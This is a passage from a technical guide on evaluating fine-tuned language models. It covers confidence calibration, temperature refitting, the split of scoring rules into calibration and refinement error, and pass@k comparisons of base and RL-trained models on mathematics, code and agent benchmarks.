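An evaluator should assess confidence and accuracy separately, as the TriviaQA results show. On questions answered without documents to consult, accuracy fell from 54.2 to 52.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, while AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908 and calibration error fell from 0.255 to 0.050. The model recalled no more facts than before, but its confidence became a much better guide to which of its answers were right.

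Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration when the reward encourages it. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that ranks a model's chains of reasoning by how much more probability the model gives its chosen tokens than the alternatives, and trains on that ranking. Calibration improved on arithmetic and multiple-choice tests without a loss of accuracy. The method used no human labels, so better calibration after training doesn't by itself mean the model learned new facts.

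### Before and after reasoning

For a model that reasons at length, the result depends on when the evaluator measures confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, July 2026) compared the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three versions trained further on the same set of problems. The first had supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a stronger model, and the second had reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The third had on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities at each token.

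Their measure of confidence uses the $k$ most probable next tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \log p(v)$$

When one token has almost all the probability, the others in the top $k$ have very little, so their logarithms make $c$ large. The measure describes how peaked the next-token distribution is. It is not a probability, so it has no calibration error, but it can still be used to rank problems or solutions.

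Li and colleagues measured $c$ at the first token, before the model had done any reasoning, and tested whether it was higher on problems that the model went on to solve by majority vote. They also averaged $c$ over each full solution, kept the most confident tenth of the solutions, and took a vote among those.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident tenth |
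|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

On average across four sets of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning gave the least useful confidence before reasoning and the most useful confidence afterwards. Measuring confidence only at the first token would suggest that reinforcement learning had ruined the model's ability to predict which problems it could solve, while measuring it only after completed solutions would suggest that the training had improved that ability.

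An AUROC of 0.320 still carries information, because the ranking can be reversed. On MATH-500, the largest of the four sets, the reinforcement-learning version scored 0.255. Treating low confidence as a sign of success would raise that to 0.745, slightly above the distilled version's 0.734. The first token of a solution is often a stock opening, so its predictability may depend more on the type of problem than on the model's chance of solving it.

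The advantage after reasoning also calls for some caution, because more than half of the 5.4-point gain came from AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 29.3 to 40.7 per cent. The extra step made no difference on AMC 2023. Still, choosing confident solutions hardly helped the original model, so reinforcement learning appears to have done more than raise the model's confidence equally in everything it writes.

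### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat template's markers for the "user" and "assistant" turns also affect confidence. They first separated the effect of the chat template from that of instruction tuning, using base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. With the same plain prompt for both versions, the average calibration error was 13.1 percentage points higher for the instruction-tuned models. Adding the chat template raised it by another 2.7 points. The total increase varied widely between models. The error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2 to 42.1 points for Gemma 3 4B.

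They then placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or the user's turn, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The instruction-tuned models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn.

| Measure | Extra confidence, average of six models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
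| Stated phrase | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

In this test the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, including those the model would not have chosen. The effect therefore comes from where the answer appears, not from whether the model produced it. Since only one option is correct, the four confidences should add up to 100 per cent. They added up to between 198 and 315 per cent in the assistant's turn, depending on the measure, and between 135 and 243 per cent in the user's turn.

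Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. This method brought calibration much closer to that of base models. Much of the improvement may come from lower confidence on every answer, which helps any overconfident model. Their main results don't include AUROC, which could show whether confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

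The effect can also distort a comparison between checkpoints. A base model usually receives a question and a proposed answer as plain text that doesn't mark the answer as its own. If the fine-tuned model receives its answer in the assistant's turn, part of its higher confidence comes from the format. The evaluator can avoid this by presenting the answer to both models as someone else's suggestion, and by having both judge the same set of answers as well as their own.

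### Saying yes and believing yes

P(True) and all other measures based on output probabilities share a more basic problem. The probability that a model says "yes" may differ from the probability it assigns to "yes" being true. Suppose a model's internal state implies a 60 per cent chance that an answer is correct. If training rewards the model only for whether its verdict is right, it does best by always saying "yes". An evaluator who treated its output probability as its confidence would wrongly conclude that it was 100 per cent certain.

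The results from Xie and colleagues fit this account, because their models' probabilities look more like yes-or-no decisions than estimates. The starting model's confidence was close to zero on answers that were rarely right, and jumped to nearly one when accuracy passed a certain level. After GRPO and DPO, the jump on TriviaQA came at an accuracy of about 50 per cent, which is where a model rewarded for correct verdicts should switch from "no" to "yes".

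Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence falls below a chosen threshold. Before fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25 to 31 per cent, because few answers had intermediate confidence. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2 to 84 per cent.

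So poor calibration of output probabilities doesn't prove that a model has lost track of what it knows. Calibration is still worth measuring, because anyone who plans to use a number as a probability needs to know whether it works as one, and the test doesn't depend on any theory of what a model believes. Asking for a percentage avoids part of the objection, since the model then has to report an estimate instead of choosing a verdict. But the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested were still poorly calibrated when they stated percentages. With answers in the assistant's turn, the calibration error averaged 0.61 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.39 for the base models.

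An evaluator can plot P(True) against accuracy to check whether the model is giving verdicts rather than probabilities. A sudden jump in P(True) near 50 per cent accuracy suggests that it is, while a curve that rises gradually but lies above the accuracy suggests ordinary overconfidence. AUROC is useful in both cases because it depends on how answers are ranked, and even probabilities of 0.990 and 0.999 can be ranked. If AUROC falls after fine-tuning by more than sharpening can explain, the claim that the model is only giving verdicts is a weaker defence, since a model that could still tell its right answers from its wrong ones would normally give "yes" a higher probability for the right ones.

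## Removing the change in sharpness and scoring what is left

If fine-tuning has only sharpened a model, a higher temperature should repair its calibration, as a temperature of 2.5 largely did for Anthropic's RLHF model. An evaluator can test for this by giving each model its own best temperature and then comparing how much probability the two models give to the right answers. A uniform change in sharpness can't explain any difference that remains.

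### Splitting the loss in two

Log loss and the Brier score each combine two kinds of error. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, set out the split, which holds for every proper scoring rule. Let $p$ be the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, and let $c$ be how often each of those answers is actually right, across all the questions that get the same $p$. For log loss,

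$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_{\text{right}}\right] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i c_i \log \frac{c_i}{p_i}\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\sum_i c_i \log c_i\Bigr]$$

and for the Brier score, summed over all the answers, with $y_i = 1$ for the right one and 0 for the others,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)\Bigr]$$

The first term on the right is the calibration error, which is zero when $p$ equals $c$. The second is the refinement error, which measures how uncertain the right answer remains once we know the model's probabilities. Suppose a model is right on 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions and gives 70 per cent confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero and its refinement error is 0.61 nats. If it instead gives 90 per cent confidence on half the questions and 50 per cent on the rest, and is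 right at those rates, its calibration error is still zero but its refinement error falls to 0.51 nats.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) uses a three-term version of the split, in which the Brier score is uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Reliability is the calibration error, and uncertainty minus resolution is the refinement error. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so two models tested on the same questions can differ in refinement only through resolution.

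### Why recalibration isolates refinement

Recalibration replaces $p$ with $g(p)$, where $g$ is a function chosen after training. Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any such function can reach. All questions with the same $p$ get the same forecast $g(p)$. Among those questions, the answers are right with frequencies $c$, and the expected loss under a proper scoring rule is lowest when the forecast equals $c$. The best function therefore removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error.

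Sharpening is a function of $p$, and raising the new probabilities to the power $1/\alpha$ reverses it, so sharpening can't change the refinement error. In the three-answer example, the error splits as follows:

| | Starting model | Sharpened | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.03 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Refinement part | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Best temperature | 1 | 3 | 0.45 |
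| Log loss at that temperature | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Brier score at that temperature | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The sharpened model's log loss returns to exactly the starting value. The re-ranked model was underconfident, so it needs a temperature below 1, which changes its probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.69, 0.22 and 0.09. Its remaining advantage over the starting model is 0.23 nats per question.

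In practice, an evaluator can't search all possible functions, because some would memorise the questions used for fitting. Adjusting only the temperature carries little of that risk, because it fits a single number, but it may leave some calibration error, and the loss after refitting is then higher than the true refinement error. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature removes all the calibration error in a simplified case with two equally common answers and bell-shaped scores, but a language model's answers may not fit that case.

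Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues argued in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) that log loss compares models fairly only when each model runs at its best temperature. They combined the predictions of several image classifiers, with and without averaging over altered copies of each image. Averaging over the copies appeared to make the predictions worse at the default temperature, but improved them once each version had its own fitted temperature.

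The choice between checkpoints from one training run can change in the same way. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) compared checkpoints from successive passes through an instruction-tuning dataset, before and after averaging model weights and refitting the temperature. The ranking of the first and second passes reversed on test loss, and the ranking of the second and third reversed on MMLU accuracy. Refitting the temperature doesn't change a model's top answers, so the MMLU reversal must have come from the averaging.

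### The procedure

1. Collect every answer that either model gave to a question, add the reference answer, and group them by meaning. Both models then have the same list of possible answers.
2. Estimate each model's probability for every group. For multiple-choice questions, use the rescaled option probabilities. For open questions, draw equal numbers of samples from both models and count them, adding half a count to each group so that no probability is zero.
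3. Split the questions at random into two halves. On the first half, find the temperature that gives each model, including the starting model, its lowest log loss.
4. Apply those temperatures to the estimated probabilities on the second half, and compute log loss and the Brier score. Then swap the halves. Ashukha and colleagues repeat this over five random splits and average the results.
5. For each question, subtract the fine-tuned model's loss from the starting model's. Draw a new set of questions with replacement about 2,000 times and compute the average difference each time. The middle 95 per cent of those averages is the confidence interval.

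With $\beta = 1/T$, step 3 minimises

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^{n} \Bigl[ -\beta \log p_{q,\text{right}} + \log \sum_i p_{q,i}^{\,\beta} \Bigr]$$

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, show that this function is convex, so a simple search finds the best value if one exists. There is no best value when the model's top answer is right on every question used for fitting, because the loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. The fitting half therefore has to include some questions the model gets wrong.

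An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that fine-tuning added nothing, as Brom and Weigang stress for comparisons of this kind. The evaluator should decide beforehand the smallest gain that would matter, and rule out a meaningful gain only if the whole interval lies below it.

When a model reasons before answering, an evaluator can score the answer probabilities after each chain of reasoning, or average them over several chains and score the average. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that whenever the chains disagree, averaging the probabilities first gives a lower, and so better, Brier score than averaging the separate scores. If two chains give the right answer to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.50. The average probability, 0.6, scores 0.32. A fair comparison therefore uses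 the same number of chains for the original and fine-tuned models.

Gao and colleagues refitted temperatures this way to compare two training methods on four models with 0.6 billion to 3.8 billion parameters. One method was GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, and the other trained the final answer probabilities directly on the Brier score. They fitted a temperature for every model, including the untrained ones, on separate questions. For all four models, the second method still had the better Brier score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so its advantage was more than a uniform difference in sharpness.

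### Errors that one temperature can't fix

The temperature has to be fitted on questions like those in the test. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature for Llama-2-7b-Chat on general instruction data. Its calibration error on MMLU fell only from 0.298 to 0.270, while a small added network that chose a temperature for each token reduced it to 0.125. They explain that tokens containing facts or answers make up only a small part of ordinary text. Fitting the temperature on labelled questions works much better. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, did this separately for each model and lowered the error from 10.8 to 1.5 per cent for a post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.7 to 2.3 per cent for a post-trained Qwen2.5 14B.

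Even a well-fitted temperature can leave large calibration errors in individual subjects. Brom and Weigang tested Laya, a model that assigns probabilities to options supplied by the user, on Portuguese requests to a voice assistant. A single temperature reduced the calibration error of its multilingual version from 0.110 to 0.045, but the error on requests about dates and times was still 0.312. Part of that gap arises because calibration error is inflated when it is measured on a small group of questions. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the overall figure. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports an overall calibration error of 0.28 per cent, but errors of 1.1 to 4.0 per cent in every subject area.

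Fitting a single temperature to each model can produce a false sign of learning. Suppose the starting model is overconfident in law and underconfident in medicine, and fine-tuning only evens out its confidence. A single temperature can't correct both errors in the starting model, so the fine-tuned model will have the lower loss after refitting. If there are enough questions, the evaluator should also fit a separate temperature for each subject in both models and check whether the fine-tuned model still has the lower loss.

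Oh and colleagues conclude that the right temperature also depends on the prompt. They raised the temperature of post-trained models to as much as 1.3 on tool-use tasks. This usually helped when the models had many attempts, but it sometimes lowered their success on the first.

### Probabilities that no temperature can recover

If fine-tuning had sharpened the three-answer model with $\alpha = 10$ instead of 3, its third answer would have a probability of about 0.0001. Fifty samples would almost certainly not include it, and refitting the temperature can't recover a difference that doesn't appear in the counts. The sharpened model would then seem to have lost knowledge.

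The half count in step 2 keeps the log loss finite, but it also determines the penalty when the right answer never appears in the samples. With five possible answers, the penalty is 4.7 nats for 50 samples and 6.9 for 500. The evaluator should report how often this happened for each model, and check that the Brier score, which can't exceed 2, ranks the models in the same order as log loss.

Rounding destroys information too. Brom and Weigang also tested Jev, a commercial model whose interface rounds probabilities to two decimals. About three quarters of its answers gave one option exactly 1.00, and no temperature changes a distribution of ones and zeros. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues that once nearly all the probability is on one token, even the unrounded differences that remain are mostly noise. It gave this as its reason for not testing other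 temperatures, so it did not test the claim. If the software reports unrounded probabilities, an evaluator can test it by fitting a temperature.

### Why calibration error and AUROC are poor substitutes

The choice of bins can hide a calibration error completely. Suppose a model gives 60 per cent confidence on 50 questions and gets 80 per cent of them right, then gives 80 per cent confidence on another 50 and gets 60 per cent right. Its calibration error is 0.20 with two bins and zero with one.

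AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so it removes a change in sharpness when every question has two options, because temperature then preserves that order. With more options, changing the temperature can reverse the order, as an earlier example showed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) considers such reversals extremely rare, but it counts only pairs of questions whose confidences tie exactly at the new temperature. It leaves out pairs whose confidences crossed before reaching that temperature, which have also changed order.

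Ashukha and colleagues identify a more serious problem with AUROC, which is that each model makes different mistakes and so is scored on a different task. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right with 90 per cent confidence, 30 wrong with 30 per cent confidence and 10 wrong with 90 per cent confidence, for an AUROC of 0.88. Fine-tuning then teaches it to answer the 30 uncertain questions correctly with 90 per cent confidence. Accuracy rises from 60 to 90 per cent, but AUROC drops to 0.50 because the only mistakes left are the 10 it makes with the same confidence as its correct answers. Scoring the probability each model gives to the true answer avoids this problem because the target is the same for both models.

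A risk–coverage curve measures discrimination better. The evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident and plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. A smaller area under the curve is better. Every question counts for both models, though the area also reflects accuracy. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, training on the Brier score let the models answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the MMLU-Pro questions at an error rate of 20 per cent, with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. When the task was to judge whether proposed answers to mathematics problems were correct, the ranking could improve while overall accuracy fell.

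### Base and instruction-tuned models on human text

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the effects of temperature and instruction tuning on the same scale. They call a model entropy-calibrated if the entropy of its own text equals its log loss on human text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \text{model}}\left[-\log p(\hat{y})\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}\left[-\log p(y)\right]$$

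The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs, with 5,000 examples of each. At temperature 1, the base models' entropy was too high and rose as they wrote, because early mistakes led to further ones. Cao and colleagues then lowered the base models' temperature in steps to 0.8, and separately tested the instruction-tuned versions. Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduced entropy and raised log loss on human text. Instruction tuning increased calibration error only in the Llama 3 models, and Cao and colleagues suspect this came from a fault in how the software split those models' text into tokens.

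Lower entropy and higher log loss could come from instruction tuning or simply from a lower temperature. Refitting the temperature of the instruction-tuned models could separate the two, but Cao and colleagues varied the temperature of the base models only. If a higher temperature brought a tuned model's log loss back to its base model's best value, the difference in loss would have come from sharpness. A loss that stayed higher would show that tuning had changed which continuations the model favours. Even then, the model might have lost no facts, since a model trained for conversation may be worse at predicting the style of an encyclopedia or a short story.

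The results also show why step 3 minimises log loss instead of matching entropy. Lowering the base models' temperature brought their entropy closer to their log loss but also raised the log loss. In theory, rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would correct the entropy without raising the log loss. This is impractical for free text but easy for a short list of grouped answers.

### Gains that refinement can't tell apart

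The loss after refitting can fall without any top answer changing. In the yes-or-no example, refinement improved by 0.10 nats because the model learned which of its answers were doubtful, while its accuracy stayed at 70 per cent. The evaluator should therefore report the accuracy of top answers next to the refitted loss.

Refinement also can't separate re-ranking from new knowledge. Suppose two fine-tuned models both give the right answer a probability of 0.8 after refitting, so both have a log loss of 0.22. Before fine-tuning, one gave that answer a probability of 0.2, and the other gave it a probability so low that it would never have appeared in practice. The second model's starting loss was higher, but when probabilities are estimated from sampled answers, the half count determines the loss for an answer that never appears. With 50 samples, you therefore can't distinguish an answer with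 a probability of one in a thousand from one the model could hardly ever have produced.

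## Counting what each model can reach in many attempts

An evaluator asks the starting model each question many times to find out whether it could already give the right answers that the fine-tuned model now favours. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in $k$ attempts.

### Estimating pass@k

If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. The evaluator doesn't know $p$, and drawing just $k$ answers gives a noisy result. The standard method is to draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

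$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 out of 10 answers are correct and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five answers from ten, and 56 of them include only wrong answers, so pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 78 per cent. Putting the observed success rate of 20 per cent into the first formula instead gives 67 per cent. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@$k$. The score for a test is the average over its questions.

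When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for each question can only be 0 or 1, so the right-hand end of a pass@k curve is the noisiest part. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ they plotted. On AIME24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one problem changes the score at that $k$ by 3.3 points.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to read the curves. If the fine-tuned model leads on the first attempt but the starting model catches up at large $k$, training has mainly increased the frequency of answers the starting model could already give. If the fine-tuned model solves problems that the starting model can't solve with the same large number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

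### The crossover in mathematics and code

Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions trained by GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They tested the models on six sets of problems, with up to 128 attempts per problem on most sets and up to 1,024 on the two competition sets.

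The RL models led at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. On AIME24, an RL lead of almost 30 points at $k = 1$ eventually disappeared. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Coding and visual reasoning tests showed the same pattern.

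Distillation had the opposite effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above its base model throughout the curve. The test can therefore detect when training extends a model's reach, which makes the RL result more convincing.

The tables in Yue and colleagues' paper only partly support their claim that base models consistently win at large $k$. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms, all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at $k = 256$ (96.4 to 97.4 per cent, against 96.2). On held-out problems from the same dataset as the training problems, three of the six matched or slightly beat the base model. As GRPO training continued, pass@256 on the held-out problems fell from the base model's 69.1 per cent to 68.3 after 150 steps and 63.9 after 450, while first-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2 to 28.3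 per cent.

### Questions gained and lost

Two models can have the same pass@k and solve different questions. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted questions by whether only the starting model, only the RL model, both or neither gave at least one correct answer. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 2,048 in other subjects, but only 256 for OLMo-2.

| RL model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
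|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model has a 1 in $n$ chance of solving a question on each attempt, $n$ attempts will include a success about 63 per cent of the time. Two runs of the same model would then disagree on almost half of such questions, with about as many gains as losses. ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses are far too uneven to be explained by chance alone, but the figures for Phi-4 and OLMo-2 could be due to chance. Running the starting model twice shows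 how many apparent gains to expect without any training.

The starting models had also solved far more questions than they had missed, so there were more questions to lose than to gain. ProRL's starting model had solved 2,563 questions and missed 841. Version 2 missed 6.8 per cent of the questions the starting model had solved, and solved 5.7 per cent of those it had missed. The questions the starting model had missed were also the hardest, so the raw counts of losses and gains make the training look more one-sided than it was.

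Results varied widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96 per cent of puzzles on the first attempt and its starting model solved 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent on the first attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, with 40 per cent to ProRL's 30 per cent. On a task called boxnet, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, with 49 per cent to the starting model's 35 per cent.

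ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection and usually answered in the expected format, while its starting model often did not. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and wrote rules to recover correct answers in other formats. Without those rules, ProRL would have appeared to solve some puzzles that its starting model couldn't, when the only difference was formatting.

### More varied tokens, less varied answers

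Wu and colleagues also measured the entropy of tokens and of final answers, using 32 responses to each question in five sets of mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives the average before and after RL, with entropy in nats.

| RL model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
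| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |

In ProRL and DAPO-32B, token choices became less predictable, but final answers became more concentrated. A model can reach the same answer by many routes, so high token entropy is not evidence that it is exploring more answers.

The total entropy of a response also depends on its length. ProRL's responses shrank from an average of 10,422 tokens to 6,479, and their total entropy, roughly estimated by multiplying length by average entropy per token, fell by about a quarter. In DAPO-32B, both length and average entropy rose, so its reasoning became more varied overall even as its answers converged.

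### Cases in which training extended a model's reach

The best-known claim that RL can expand what a model can solve comes from ProRL, a method Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2025. ProRL runs RL for much longer than usual on a broad mix of tasks. It penalises the model for diverging from a reference copy but periodically resets that copy, so the model can keep moving away from its starting point. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) summarise the case for ProRL, which is that earlier experiments may have stayed within one subject and stopped before any real exploration began. ProRL's developers also acknowledged some losses in pass@k, and four of them later worked with Wu on the analysis that found more losses than gains.

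*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages. The model first exploits answers that already work, which can narrow its reach. With prolonged training it explores, which can widen its reach again. Training runs tracked step by step don't clearly show the second stage. When Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5B model through 300 steps of RL, its losses on Olympiad problems grew from 22 to 61 and its gains shrank from 13 to 5. On two other sets it briefly gained more than it lost, then fell back. These runs may have been too short to reach the second stage.

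A problem that a model never solves gives RL no reward to learn from, but the model may still have all the skills that a solution requires. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that RL can teach a model to combine such skills, so a model can learn to do a task through training even if it never produced a complete solution beforehand.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested this idea by giving two models the same RL training. The model that already had the component skills stayed well ahead of its starting point even at $k = 512$. The model that lacked some of them no longer led its starting point by about $k = 32$. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the starting model practically could not solve the hardest problems even with 1,024 attempts, but after RL it solved them reliably within 16. Training the model to imitate its own successes improved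 it faster than RL at first, but then progress stalled.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that navigates mazes from images. The starting model never solved the harder mazes, even with up to 512 attempts, while the trained version solved about 10 per cent of mazes with two turns.

Ordinary mathematics training can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B became able to solve some problems during training that it had failed in 256 attempts, though losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Training only on problems unsolved in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Much of the loss may therefore come from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

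These experiments show that RL can extend a model's reach, but not that a typical training run does, since several of them used tasks designed to require a new combination of known skills. Wen and colleagues also note that most research on RLVR has used models with no more than 32 billion parameters because of the cost.

### Results on agent tasks

Base models have seen a lot of mathematics and code in pretraining but far fewer examples of agent work, in which a model calls tools over many steps. Post-training might therefore expand the range of tasks they can solve more in agent work than in mathematics or code. Oh and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from four families. They ran each model up to 128 times per task on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on two tests of tool use, BFCL and ACEBench.

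The post-trained models were usually ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them in most settings as the number of attempts increased. On WebShop, the Gemma 4 31B base model completed more than 85 per cent of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, against 56 per cent for its post-trained version. The 31B base model moved ahead after about three attempts, but the 4B base model had not caught up with its post-trained version after 128.

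Post-training made the 31B model more likely to complete a WebShop task on every attempt or on none. The share of tasks it completed on some attempts but not others fell from 87.6 to 30.0 per cent. The share it always completed rose from zero to 26 per cent, and the share it never completed rose from 12.4 to 44 per cent.

Oh and colleagues summarise such changes in a measure called the Sharpening Tax. They first compute how much a model gains from retries, as a share of its first-attempt failures:

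$$S(K) = \frac{P_K - \bar{P}}{1 - P_1}$$

Here $P_k$ stands for pass@k, and $\bar{P}$ is the average of $P_1$ to $P_{K-1}$. The tax is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the post-trained model's. At $K = 128$ it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. The tax can be positive even when the post-trained model solves more tasks. Suppose a base model scores 20 per cent with one attempt and 36 per cent with two, while the post-trained model scores 60 and 64 per cent. Then $S(2)$ is 0.2 for the base model and 0.1 for the post-trained model, so the tax is 0.1. An evaluator should therefore report the pass@k scores as well.

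Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple general prompt and a more forgiving parser for tool calls, which raised average pass@32 on BFCL from 15 to 49 per cent for the eight they tested both ways. They ran the post-trained models with their reasoning mode turned off. They also kept each benchmark's standard set-up for these models, because the same changes made them perform worse. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the lost coverage came from RL.

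### Lucky answers

With enough attempts, guessing alone can solve a problem that has a short answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100 per cent after 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among those 30 answers would find the right one 97 per cent of the time in 100 attempts. Random guessing would find an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, 64 per cent of the time in 1,024 attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for this reason.

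Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts.

| Test | Base model: problems with at least one sound solution | RL model: problems with at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

They left out another AIME24 problem for the base model because the model's solution skipped steps. The check shows that many of the base model's rare successes were real solutions, but six competition problems are too few to show how much guessing contributes at large $k$.

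Wen and colleagues reached a different conclusion using CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the RL model, and had a smaller reasoning model judge each solution several times. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL model. Under the stricter measure, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, which the base model solved correctly within a few attempts, and the RL model showed no improvement on Minerva.

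This result weakens the inference from ordinary pass@k on hard competition problems, but it depends on the judge being reliable. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand and tried strict and lenient voting rules, but the judge could still favour the fuller explanations that RL models tend to write. It would also have to be extremely accurate at large $k$, because one wrongly approved solution in a thousand counts the problem as solved. A wrong program is much less likely to pass a thorough set of tests by luck, so coding problems give cleaner evidence.

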